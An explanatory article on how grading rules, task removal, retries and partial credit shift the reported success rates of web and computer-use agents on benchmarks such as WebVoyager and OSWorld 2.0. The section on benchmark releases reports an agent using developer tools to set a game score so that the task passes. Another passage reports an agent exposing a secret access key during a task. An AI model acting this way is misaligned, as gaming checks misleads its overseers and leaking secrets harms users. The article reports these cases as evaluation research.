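# Grading web and computer-use agents: how the evaluation protocol changes the reported success rate

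## What a success rate measures and how a run is graded

Web and computer-use agents are programs that carry out tasks in a browser or on a desktop by clicking, typing and scrolling. A large language model receives an instruction and a view of the screen, picks an action, receives the new screen, and repeats the process until it stops. Developers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. They usually publish the success rate, which is the share of counted tasks judged successful.

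A person or a program has to judge whether each run succeeded. The evaluation protocol includes the rules for making that judgment and the rules on which tasks count, what success means and how many attempts the agent gets. Changing the protocol can change the success rate even when the agent stays the same. For example, *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Operator scored 61.3% when people graded its runs, but 71.8% when one language model graded the same runs and 58.3% when another did. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats a score as the output of a pipeline in which the agent's ability is only one input.

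### From an instruction to a percentage

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that attempts tasks on the open web, such as "Find the cost of a 2-year protection for PS4 on Amazon." At each step, the agent receives a history of its own actions and a screenshot on which numbered boxes mark the links, buttons and text fields. It writes a short line of reasoning and then one action, such as clicking a numbered element, typing into a field, going back or giving an answer. It has at most 15 steps. In the published example of the PS4 task, the agent finds the console, then the price of the two-year plan, and answers "$30.99". The run, or trajectory, is the full record of that attempt: the screenshots, the actions and the final answer.

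The grader, whether a person or a program, must decide whether $30.99 was the price of a two-year plan for that console on Amazon that day. The grader cannot tell from the answer alone, because an agent that misread the page and quoted the price of a three-year plan would return an equally plausible number. He et al. found runs in which the agent overlooked part of the instruction and gave an only partly correct answer. Their human graders therefore saw every screenshot and action before marking a run as a success or a failure.

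Each run is graded as a success or a failure, regardless of how many steps the agent wasted. The agent succeeded on about 380 of 643 tasks, or 59.1%. A single wrong verdict shifts that rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, but 64 wrong verdicts in the same direction shift it by about ten points.

### The benchmarks, and why live sites rarely have a fixed answer

The name WebVoyager refers to the agent just described, to its set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites (including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights), and often to the language-model grader that came with them. Online-Mind2Web, from Xue and colleagues, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, grouped into three difficulty levels by the number of steps a person needs.

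The other two benchmarks run on machines that the evaluator controls. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on self-hosted sites: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content-management system, all with data imported from real counterparts. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 desktop tasks inside virtual machines, each with its own starting state and evaluation script. The best agent in the original paper completed 12.24% of them. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. It also introduces a successor with 108 much longer workflows, of which the best agent completed 20.6%.

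Many tasks on live websites have no single, stable correct answer. He et al. gave each WebVoyager task a reference answer but labelled only 22.3% of these answers "golden", meaning complete and stable in the short term. Some of the remaining tasks were open-ended, such as a request for a summary. Others had too many acceptable answers to list or depended on real-time information, such as the price of a flight.

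A booking task runs into several of these difficulties at once. One WebVoyager instruction asks for a hotel in Bali with free WiFi and air conditioning for the first days of January 2024. Many hotels could satisfy the request, and which ones have rooms depends on when the agent searches. Those dates have passed, so the evaluator must choose new ones before running the task. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergence WebVoyager* that the evaluator's location also matters, because some sites change their language or layout, or add a consent banner, depending on the visitor's country.

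Self-hosting removes most of this variation. WebArena's scripts return each site to the same initial state, and OSWorld restores a snapshot of the virtual machine, so a stored answer stays correct. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, say such resets are necessary for reproducible results, because interface updates, data changes and network faults alter how live services behave. But self-hosted sandboxes are less realistic than the live web. Modern websites are hard to copy, so sandboxes contain few sites, and Akkil and colleagues note that the copies lack many of the date pickers, pop-ups and embedded frames that agents struggle with on the real web.

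### Three families of protocol

In a manual protocol, people grade every run. For Online-Mind2Web, at least two annotators labelled each run, and a third settled any conflict. People can recognise a correct answer that nobody listed in advance, such as a suitable hotel, but a team can grade only as many runs as its annotators have time for.

In an automatic protocol, software grades every run, using either a scripted check or a language-model judge. A scripted check is code that tests the result against a stored rule. WebArena's simplest scripts require the agent's answer to match a reference exactly or to contain it. For tasks that change something on the site, other WebArena scripts look for the change, such as a newly placed order. OSWorld's scripts inspect the machine after the run, for example to see whether Amazon's cookies have been removed from the browser. A language-model judge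 is a model that receives the task and some part of the run and returns a verdict. For example, He and colleagues gave GPT-4V the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots. The two kinds of grader can overlap, since one of WebArena's answer checks uses GPT-4 to decide whether two phrasings mean the same thing.

In a hybrid protocol with selective review, an automatic grader marks every run and people re-grade only some. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran the original grading script on all 165 tasks of a WebArena subset and then had people review the failures. For their best configuration of GPT-5.5, the script passed 51 runs (30.91%) and the reviewers added 12 more, for a total of 63 (38.18%). Because nobody re-graded the passes, the review could not lower the rate.

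### True and false verdicts

Evaluators usually measure a grader's errors by comparing its verdicts with those of careful human reviewers who can see the whole run. The human verdicts are imperfect too. When Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues had a second expert re-grade some of the runs in *AgentRewardBench* (2025), the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. The arithmetic below assumes the human verdicts are correct.

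Suppose an agent makes 600 runs, of which 420 (70%) truly succeed and 180 truly fail. A language-model judge grades them all and produces this table:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 357 | 63 | 420 |
| True failure | 54 | 126 | 180 |
| Total | 411 | 189 | 600 |

The 357 and the 126 are correct verdicts. The 54 are false positives, failed runs that the judge passed, and the 63 are false negatives, successful runs that it failed. Four measures follow from these cells:

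- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of true successes that the grader fails: 63 of 420, or 15%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of true failures that the grader passes: 54 of 180, or 30%.
- Precision is the share of passes that are true successes: 357 of 411, or 86.9%.
- The agreement rate is the share of all runs on which grader and reference give the same verdict: 483 of 600, or 80.5%.

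The error rates in this hypothetical example are ordinary. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested WebJudge, the judge that accompanies Online-Mind2Web, against human labels. WebJudge had an FNR of 12% and an FPR of 40% on one set of 106 runs, and an FNR of 33% and an FPR of 22% on another set of 140.

FPR and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on how many failed runs the judge passes. FPR divides that number by all failed runs, whereas precision is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded, so it depends heavily on how good the agent is. If the same judge grades 600 runs from a weaker agent with only 120 true successes, it passes 102 of those and 144 of the 480 failures. Its precision drops to 41%, although its FNR and FPR have not changed.

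### Why two graders can agree often and still have a low kappa

Agreement looks impressive whenever one verdict dominates. Let two graders each pass 90 of 100 runs. They both pass 82, both fail 2, and split on the other 16, which makes an agreement rate of 84%. But two graders who handed out 90 passes each at random would agree on about 82 runs: 81 shared passes (0.9 × 0.9) and one shared failure (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders get beyond that level:

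kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The low value reflects a real weakness, since the second grader fails only two of the ten runs that the first fails. If the verdicts were instead divided evenly between pass and fail, with 42 shared passes, 42 shared failures and the same 16 disagreements, agreement would still be 84%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.68. For the judge in the 600-run example, chance agreement is 57.4% and kappa is 0.54.

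One lopsided case comes from Rosset and colleagues, who re-graded 593 WebVoyager runs by a GPT-5 agent with their own, stricter judge. Their judge passed 71.0% of the runs, while the benchmark's judge had passed 90.6%. The two agreed on 78% of the runs, but kappa was only 0.33 because the benchmark's judge had passed 72% of the runs that the stricter one failed. Kappa can even be negative when agreement is high. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning, reports 78.6% exact agreement on one rating scale with a kappa of −0.11, and calls this the "kappa paradox".

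A high kappa should also be checked for dependence on how the runs were sampled. In *TeleGen* (2026), an annotator who could not see the automatic verdicts re-graded 60 runs from a WebVoyager-style evaluation and agreed with the verdicts on 54, for a kappa of 0.80. The sample deliberately included 30 passes and 30 failures, which keeps chance agreement at 50%. Reweighting to the real mix of 493 passes and 154 failures lowers kappa only to about 0.78, so the high kappa here does not depend on the balanced sample.

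Some researchers would not use kappa to choose a judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa measures consistency between two raters rather than accuracy against the truth, and that it can fall toward zero when one verdict is rare, even if the judge handles that verdict well. Kappa is still a useful warning beside a raw agreement rate, but evaluators need the FNR and FPR to determine whether the published success rate is too high or too low.

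### From error rates to the reported rate

Call the true success rate p. Out of N runs, pN truly succeed, and the grader passes a share (1 − FNR) of them. The other (1 − p)N truly fail, and the grader passes a share FPR of those. Adding the two groups of passes and dividing by N gives

reported rate = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same identity in terms of sensitivity (1 − FNR) and specificity (1 − FPR). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the identity the classical misclassification relationship and credits the correction that follows from it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

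In the running example the identity gives 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.685. The judge passes 357 + 54 = 411 runs and reports 68.5%, only a point and a half below the truth. Yet it got 117 verdicts wrong, almost one in five. The rate comes out nearly right only because 63 wrong failures and 54 wrong passes almost cancel, and the balance is an accident of this agent's true rate. With the same judge and other agents:

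| True rate | Reported rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41.0% | +21.0 |
| 50% | 57.5% | +7.5 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 70% | 68.5% | −1.5 |
| 90% | 79.5% | −10.5 |

The two kinds of error cancel when the true success rate p equals FPR / (FPR + FNR), which here is 0.30 / 0.45, or 66.7%. If p is lower, the judge overstates the success rate because there are more failures to pass by mistake. If p is higher, the judge understates it because there are more successes to reject by mistake.

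Judge errors also shrink the measured gap between agents. Each point of true improvement adds only 1 − FNR − FPR, or 0.55 of a point, to the reported rate, so agents with true rates of 60% and 80% appear at 63% and 74%. This calculation assumes the judge has the same error rates on both agents, which may not be true. Using their stricter judge as the reference, Rosset and colleagues found that WebVoyager's judge passed 60% of the failed runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, and 72% of those by GPT-5.

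## Deciding which tasks count and what counts as success

Even with perfect grading, an agent's reported success rate depends on the rules for counting and scoring tasks. An evaluator has to decide which tasks stay in the denominator, what to do when a website blocks the agent, and whether a half-finished task earns any credit. The evaluator should decide before the first run, because afterwards it is obvious which choices would raise the success rate.

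### Problems in the WebVoyager tasks

Akkil and colleagues had two annotators independently review all 643 WebVoyager tasks to check whether each instruction was clear and what would count as success, and also compared 11 published results on the benchmark. They list 11 shortcomings, five in the tasks and six in how developers run, grade and report them. The audit comes from Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent, Agent-E, and Agent-E's two results are the only ones in the comparison with every detail filled in. Still, anyone can check the complaints about the tasks against the public task list.

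More than 75 tasks name fixed dates, many of which have passed. If 75 impossible tasks stayed in the list, a perfect agent could score at most 88.3% (568 of 643). Developers therefore move the dates, but in different ways. The Agent-E team added eight months. *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, a 2024 company report by Zunic on an open-source agent, describes raising the year by one. Many other evaluations give no method. How far ahead the date falls affects difficulty, because some booking sites make the agent click through a calendar month by month. Akkil and colleagues replaced the dates with offsets, so a hotel stay in Bali always begins 20 days after the run.

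About 15% of the tasks hardly need a browser. One asks for the current men's 100 metres world record, which is probably in a language model's training data and can be found with any search engine. Such tasks raise every agent's score. For example, an agent that passes all of them and 60% of the rest scores 66%.

Other tasks are ambiguous. One instruction begins "Book a highly-rated hotel", although such tasks often only intend for the agent to find one. A grader who takes "book" literally will fail every agent that stops at the listing. Another task asks for locksmiths in Texas City that are open now, so the right answer depends on the hour.

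WebVoyager also gives the agent a starting website without requiring it to stay there. An agent looking for a vegetarian lasagna recipe with at least four stars starts on a recipe site, but it can switch to a search engine if it fails there. Akkil and colleagues name the site in the instruction and fail any agent that finishes on another site. They argue that this better reflects workplaces, where policy often limits which sites an agent may use. A home cook would probably accept the recipe from any site. Both rules are defensible, but the stricter one produces a lower success rate.

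The eleven published results rarely include the test conditions. Only three give the agent's location (two in India, one in the United States), although location can change what a site shows. Only three describe what happened when the agent met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that sites use to block automated visitors, and all three counted those runs as failures.

The company's revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks and replaces the original's easy tasks with harder ones. The 68.6% that OpenAI's Operator scored on it is therefore not directly comparable with the 87% that OpenAI reported on its own selection of the original tasks.

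### Removing and rewording tasks

Developers often drop tasks they consider impossible. If they remove a share e of the tasks, and the agent would have failed all of them, the success rate rises from s to s / (1 − e).

Zunic reports that Browser Use succeeded on 89.1% of 586 tasks, or about 522. Measured against all 643 WebVoyager tasks, 522 successes make 81.2%. That is a lower bound, because it treats the 57 missing tasks as failures. Some of them really were impossible and should not count against any agent, and the agent might have completed some of the others. Zunic's examples of impossible tasks include products for which Apple no longer shows a price. Akkil and colleagues counter that many of the removed tasks were merely difficult. The possible rates, if the agent would have failed every removed task that could be done, are:

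| Removed tasks that were truly impossible | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 57 | 522 / 586 | 89.1% |
| 28 of the 57 | 522 / 615 | 84.9% |
| None | 522 / 643 | 81.2% |

Zunic reports that the company removed 55 tasks, which would leave 588 rather than 586. With 588 tasks, the agent would have about 524 successes and a lower bound of 81.5%, so the discrepancy hardly matters. The count of successes may also be too high because people re-checked only the runs that the automatic grader had failed or left undecided.

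Skyvern, another company that makes a web agent, reported 85.85% after removing eight tasks. One had asked when the Apple Vision Pro would be released, which made no sense once the product was on sale. Removing so few tasks can have raised the score by only about one point. But Skyvern also reworded tasks that it kept, and Akkil and colleagues found that it had made many tasks easier. For example, one task had asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with five stars, and Skyvern changed this to at least 4.5 stars. Five-star recipes are much rarer, and finding one often means going through several pages of results.

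Rewording is harder to spot than removal because the number of tasks stays the same. In its announcement, Skyvern mentioned only the removals and updated dates, and called the changes minor. Outsiders can find the cookie task only because the company also published its full list of modifications and a record of every run. OpenAI and Google removed an unspecified number of tasks when they tested Operator and Project Mariner, so nobody can do the same calculation for them.

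Some tasks need to be removed because they are broken. Dong and colleagues examined 150 runs recorded as failures on five benchmarks and found that seven (4.7%) came from broken tasks. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery information. Five of the seven runs came from AssistantBench, a set of questions to answer on the open web, and made up 21.7% of the 23 AssistantBench failures examined. In one of those runs, the agent got an error on DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA on Google.

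These are shares of failures, so their effect on the success rate depends on how often the agent fails. If an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks and 4.7% of those failures come from broken tasks, removing the broken tasks raises its success rate from 60% to 61.1%. Broken tasks matter more as agents improve, because they make up a growing share of failures. If two of every 100 tasks are broken, they account for 5% of the failures of an agent that scores 60% and 20% of the failures of one that scores 90%.

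Akkil and colleagues propose formally removing a task from the benchmark when it becomes impossible, and recalculating all earlier scores. Every agent is then scored on the same tasks, and the decision to drop one isn't left to a developer who has just watched an agent fail it.

### Blocked sites, retries and step limits

Many obstacles on the live web are temporary, but a removed task stays out of the benchmark. A site may be down, limit requests or show a CAPTCHA on one visit and not on the next. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 70, fails 20 through its own mistakes and meets a blocked site on the other 10. Counting the blocked runs as failures gives a success rate of 70%, while leaving them out gives 77.8% (70 of 90). Retrying them until the sites open should also give about 77.8%, if the agent does as well on those tasks as on the others.

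Akkil and colleagues set three rules for these cases:

- A person may step in only when a CAPTCHA appears on a site that the task requires.
- The evaluator may retry a run only when the failure clearly came from outside, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a temporary outage.
- The evaluator may not retry a run that failed through the agent's own reasoning, navigation or execution, and this includes crashes and bugs in the agent's software.

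The third rule matters because retries can quickly inflate the success rate. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each attempt would reach 91% if it could retry every failure once and its attempts were independent. The actual gain is usually smaller because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

Under a step limit, a run that takes too many steps counts as a failure. He et al. stopped their original WebVoyager agent after 15 steps. Zunic reports that Browser Use averaged more than 15 steps on nine of the 15 sites, including 36.2 on Google Flights. Unless the two teams counted steps differently, Browser Use had a looser limit, which may explain part of its higher score.

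The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard gives separate results for limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7, using one action per step, completed 4.6% of the tasks within 150 steps and 13.9% within 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13% at every limit. GPT-5.5 therefore scores almost three times as high as Opus 4.7 at 150 steps but slightly lower at 500.

### Outcome success and process success

Suppose an agent finds the right product, but a login page stops it from adding the product to the cart. The user has gained nothing, yet the agent made no mistake. Rosset and colleagues give such a run two separate grades. Outcome success is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the agent acted given what the environment allowed:

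process score = points earned / points available

The points are for meeting criteria that a language model writes from the instruction alone, before the run is graded. Some criteria are conditional. If the instruction is to buy organic blueberries or, failing that, ordinary ones, the criterion about ordinary blueberries counts only when the shop has no organic ones.

The agent loses no process points when it is blocked by a CAPTCHA, a login page it has no password for, a discontinued product or a fully booked restaurant. It does lose points for choosing the wrong product, claiming success without evidence, ignoring a filter it needed or giving up after one failed attempt. In the example with 100 tasks, the agent achieves outcome success on 70. If it also acted correctly on all ten blocked tasks, it achieves process success on 80. A developer who publishes the process figure as the success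 rate therefore reports 80% instead of 70%, although the agent completed no more tasks.

Whether a block is outside the agent's control depends on what "the agent" includes. The language model cannot choose how the browser appears to a website, but the developer can. Skyvern ran its test in cloud browsers and argued that most benchmarks use local ones, which have safer IP addresses and arouse less suspicion. Zunic reported that Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, sometimes blocked Browser Use, and planned to rotate the agent's IP addresses. Someone choosing a product should count blocked runs as failures, because customers will meet the same blocks. Someone comparing the language models inside two products has good reason to exclude those runs.

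Grading outcome success also requires rules for near misses. For example, an agent asked where the machine-learning conference NeurIPS took place in 2025 might name the main venue but omit the second one in Mexico City. Rosset and colleagues tell graders to look at the user's primary intent. They assume that someone who wants a restaurant table is flexible about the booking platform unless the request indicates otherwise, and they accept rounding $5.95 to $6.

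They are stricter about unrequested side effects. An agent that buys the right product but adds a warranty almost always fails on outcome, though it loses only part of its process score. *OSWorld 2.0* instead checks for side effects on a subset of tasks and reports them separately from the completion score, so an agent can do damage without losing credit for the task. In one run, an agent uploaded a code repository but exposed a secret access key stored in one of the files.

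### All-or-nothing and partial credit

A yes-or-no grade treats an agent that did nothing the same as one that missed the last step of a two-hour job. OSWorld's published scores are usually read as pass rates, although the scoring scripts from Xie and colleagues can award partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* makes partial credit central to its design. Its scripts, with some help from a language model, check the machine's final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. The benchmark reports both full completion, which is the share of tasks on which the agent passed every checkpoint, and a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoint credit the agent earned.

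An agent's partial score can be much higher than the share of tasks it finishes. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints, and these chances were independent, its partial score would be 95% but it would finish only 25% of the tasks (0.95^27). In practice, an agent's errors cluster in certain tasks. The best agent in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The finished tasks contributed 20.6 points to that score, so the other 34.2 came from the 79.4% of tasks it left unfinished, where it earned 43% of the available credit on average.

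Partial credit may not match how much work an observer would say an agent did. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026), a company's report on its own agent, describes a task that required booking four vaccine appointments. Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked a rule about dose spacing, made three of the four bookings and scored 0.4. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0 because it typed the patient's name as "Jennifer" instead of "Jeniffer" on every form, although the booking site accepted the name each time.

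Partial scores and full-completion rates can also rank agents differently. When agents could take several actions per step, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Partial scores help developers see progress on long tasks that agents rarely finish. Someone who wants an agent to file an expense claim needs the full-completion rate, because an incomplete claim won't be reimbursed.

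*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and the agent must complete each one before it can attempt the next. A language-model judge reads the whole run and decides which subgoals the agent completed. A subgoal counts if the judge marks it complete at any step, so an agent could receive credit for work it later undoes. The checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0 apply only to the final state, so they would give no credit for such work.

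The headline score in OSWorld-Pro is nevertheless the share of tasks on which the agent completed every feasible subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. This difference does not isolate the effect of grading by subgoals, because the tasks and the grader also changed. OSWorld-Pro tasks involve an average of 3.45 applications instead of 1.34, and some run on versions of Linux that OSWorld does not include. The grader is a language model instead of a script.

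Scoring the same runs by subgoal instead of by task changes which model ranks higher. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals but only 74.8% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best task score, 77.7%, though it completed fewer of the feasible subgoals, 86.7%.

These figures count only feasible subgoals. The score ignores subgoals that turned out to be impossible, for example because they required a menu option that did not exist. Wang and colleagues relied on human annotators to identify these. The annotators labelled 15.3% of the cases infeasible, while the most accurate judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, labelled only 5.1% that way. If the judge had also decided which subgoals counted, agents would have failed tasks for missing subgoals that nobody could complete.

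### Why OSWorld 2.0 scores seemed to jump from 20.6% to 73%

When XLANG Lab introduced OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, the best full-completion score was 20.6%. By the end of August, companies had published scores of 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73% for Simular's agent, Sai. Most of the apparent increase comes from reporting partial credit instead of full completion.

Simular calls the 73% a "success rate" in its opening paragraph, but a chart caption further down labels it a partial score. The company reports a full-completion rate of 28.25% for Sai. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists 62.6% for Sol without naming the measure, but this is also a partial score. The same table lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 54.8%, exactly the partial score XLANG Lab had reported for that model, and the public leaderboard gives Sol a partial score of 62.72% and a full-completion rate of 27.34%.

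| Agent | Source | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab, June | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public leaderboard | 27.34% | 62.72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public leaderboard | 31.43% | 68.31% |
| Sai | Simular, August | 28.25% | 73.0% |

Agents improved over the summer. From Opus 4.8 to Sai, the partial score rose by 18.2 points and full completion by 7.65. Comparing Opus 4.8's full completion rate (20.6%) with Sai's partial score (73%) would wrongly suggest a gain of 52.4 points. Part of the improvement may come from the set-up, because Sai combines several frontier and specialist models while the other rows each test a single model. The ranking also depends on the measure, since Sai has the highest partial score in the table but Opus 5 fully completed more tasks.

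The label "success rate" misled at least one journalist. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, took the 73% to mean that Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help, when it had finished fewer than three in ten.

Sites that collect benchmark results show different measures. Epoch AI, a research group, charts full completion and keeps the partial score in its downloadable data. Steel.dev, which runs a leaderboard of agents, ranks them by partial score because that score separates the agents more clearly. The same model can therefore appear at 27% on one site and 63% on another.

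Since August, the benchmark version has mattered too. The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice at maximum effort, once with 31.43% full completion and once with 44.33%. The higher entry has a partial score of 77.67%, which Simular says comes from a newer release, OSWorld 2.1. In October, Simular reported that Sai had reached 41.7% full completion on that release, with a partial score of 77.3%, or 79.4% when it counted repeated runs.

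New benchmark releases change the grading as well as the tasks. One task requires a minimum score in a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. Claude Opus 4.7 used the browser's developer tools to set the score to 150. The older grading script gave that run full marks, but the newer one gives zero to any run that uses those tools.

Steel.dev notes further differences among the scores companies have published since then. Anthropic's 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from a run with modified tasks and grading. Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs on a subset of tasks that work offline. OpenAI used the same subset for GPT-6 Astra's reported 72.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on that subset with simulated latency, about three points more than OpenAI had reported for it at launch.

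## Grading by people

Human graders judge whether each run meets the definition of success. Their verdicts are also the reference for testing automatic graders, so their mistakes also affect those graders' measured error rates. A careful procedure prevents some mistakes, but people still disagree about a fair number of runs and sometimes miss the same failure.

### How a manual protocol works

The evaluator first writes success criteria for each task, because graders can interpret the same instruction differently. Akkil and colleagues give the example "search for the latest preprints about quantum computing". Some graders would pass an agent that only ran the search, while others would expect it to name a preprint in its answer. Each task in Emergence WebVoyager therefore comes with criteria that list acceptable variations of the answer and the interactions the agent must perform.

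Detailed criteria help graders agree, but they may agree on a verdict that users would dispute. For example, Xue and colleagues wrote rules for their automatic judge, WebJudge, that fail a run if the task asks for products from $25 to $200 and the agent sets the price filter to $0 to $200, even if the product it picks costs $80. Two people following that rule would almost always give the same verdict, though many shoppers would be happy with the product.

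Graders then practise on runs for which the evaluator has already settled the correct verdict. Rosset and colleagues used 10 practice runs in a study described below. Practice exposes misread criteria before they affect the count, but there is about a 60% chance that a problem occurring in 5% of runs will be missing from all ten (0.95^10).

The evaluator also decides what evidence the graders see. Graders often cannot go back to a live website later to check a price, so the record of the run has to contain the evidence. The graders used by He and colleagues saw every screenshot and action. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), which documents the tests of a Google model that operates browsers, gives the exact question put to graders. They must look at the original goal, the agent's steps and the final answer, and decide whether the agent followed all the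 instructions and answered correctly.

Xue and colleagues list only the task description, actions and screenshots as the evidence for their human grading. Without the final answer, a grader can't tell when an agent reached the right page but gave the user the wrong price. Two of the six agents, SeeAct and Agent-E, took screenshots of the full length of each page, while Browser Use, Claude and Operator captured only the visible part. Two agents could therefore take the same actions and leave the grader with proof of success for only one of them.

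Each person should grade alone, without seeing any other verdict, human or automatic. Otherwise, a high agreement rate may only mean that the second grader trusted the first. When verdicts conflict, the evaluator can add another grader, take a majority vote or have the graders discuss the run. Discussion can draw attention to a screenshot that someone overlooked, but it also lets the most confident grader decide the verdict. He and colleagues sensibly measured agreement before their annotators discussed the runs.

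Finally, the evaluator records the graders' first verdicts, their reasons and the final decision. If graders disagree on the same task for several agents, the task's instruction probably needs rewording. Publishing the verdicts lets outsiders look for such tasks too. The *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, run by the benchmark's creators, the OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, provides human verdicts for individual tasks. In *Training & evaluating browser agents*, Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for agents, announces the release of 3,772 human-verified evaluations with the full record of every run, and hopes readers will use them to find ambiguous or outdated tasks.

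### What a second and third grader add

The number of graders varies, even among evaluations on the same benchmark. According to Akkil and colleagues, one person graded each of Agent-E's WebVoyager runs, while Google had three people grade each of Project Mariner's and took the majority verdict. For most of the 643 tasks, He and colleagues used one annotator, but they used three for a subset of 300. Online-Mind2Web uses at least two graders and adds a third when they disagree, and Emergence WebVoyager uses two. Google DeepMind took the majority verdict of three graders for its Gemini model and also asked the organisers of Online-Mind2Web to validate the results on that benchmark.

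A second grader reveals which runs have doubtful verdicts, but a third is needed to settle them. Suppose each grader gets 10% of verdicts wrong, whether the run succeeded or failed, and that their mistakes are independent. Two graders will then disagree on 18% of runs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) and both be wrong on 1%. If a third person grades only the disagreements and gets 10% of those wrong, the final verdict will be wrong on 2.8% of runs (1% + 1.8%).

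For a benchmark of 300 tasks, the options compare as follows:

| Graders | Verdicts to collect | Wrong final verdicts | Reported rate if truth is 60% | Reported rate if truth is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 10% | 58.0% | 82.0% |
| Two, plus a third for conflicts | 654 | 2.8% | 59.4% | 87.8% |
| Three, majority vote | 900 | 2.8% | 59.4% | 87.8% |

Having three people grade everything is no more accurate than adding a third only when the first two disagree, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree, and it takes 246 more verdicts. The table also shows that a single grader's errors mostly cancel out when the true success rate is 60% but lower the score by eight points when it is 90%, so a single grader may be good enough for a mediocre agent but not for a very good one.

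Extra graders help much less when they all make the same mistake. For example, a cheaper product may appear in one of 60 screenshots, and all three graders may overlook it. If 5% of runs contain a failure that nobody notices, a majority vote will pass those runs however many people vote.

Published agreement figures suggest that ordinary disagreements are common. The WebVoyager paper reports a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more graders, of 0.70. At WebVoyager's success rate, any two of the three annotators therefore agreed on roughly 85% of runs. Akkil and colleagues report 95.9% agreement for Emergence WebVoyager, which would be a kappa of about 0.90 if both reviewers passed around 68.6% of Operator's runs. The reviewers still disagreed on 4.1% of the 535 runs, or about 22, and counting all of these as successes instead of failures would raise the success rate by 4.1 points.

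Akkil and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that their tasks and criteria are clearer. That is plausible, but they also changed the tasks, tested a different agent and used researchers as reviewers. A better test of written criteria would be to have two groups of graders judge the same runs, one group with the criteria and one without.

### What happened when graders saw an automatic verdict

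Rosset and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, tested human grading on 106 runs by Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web tasks. Annotators working for Browserbase graded the runs. At least two people graded each run, and a third broke ties.

The annotators graded every run twice. In the first round, they saw the task, the record of the run and a list of scoring criteria, but no scores. In the second round, they also saw the scores and verdict from the Universal Verifier, a language-model judge that Rosset and colleagues had built, and said whether they agreed. The first round was not completely independent of the verifier, because the verifier had generated the criteria.

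In the first round, pairs of annotators agreed on the outcome of 79.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.57. In the second they agreed on 82.5%, but kappa fell to 0.53 because they passed fewer runs, which raised the agreement expected by chance. They agreed less about process success, meaning whether the agent behaved sensibly, with a kappa of 0.45 in the first round and 0.40 in the second. This seems harder to judge than whether the agent finished the task.

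After seeing the verifier's output, the annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. The error rates that Rosset and colleagues publish for the verifier imply that the final human verdicts included 29 successes in the first round and 17 in the second. The human-graded success rate therefore fell from 27.4% to 16.0%, although the annotators and the runs were the same.

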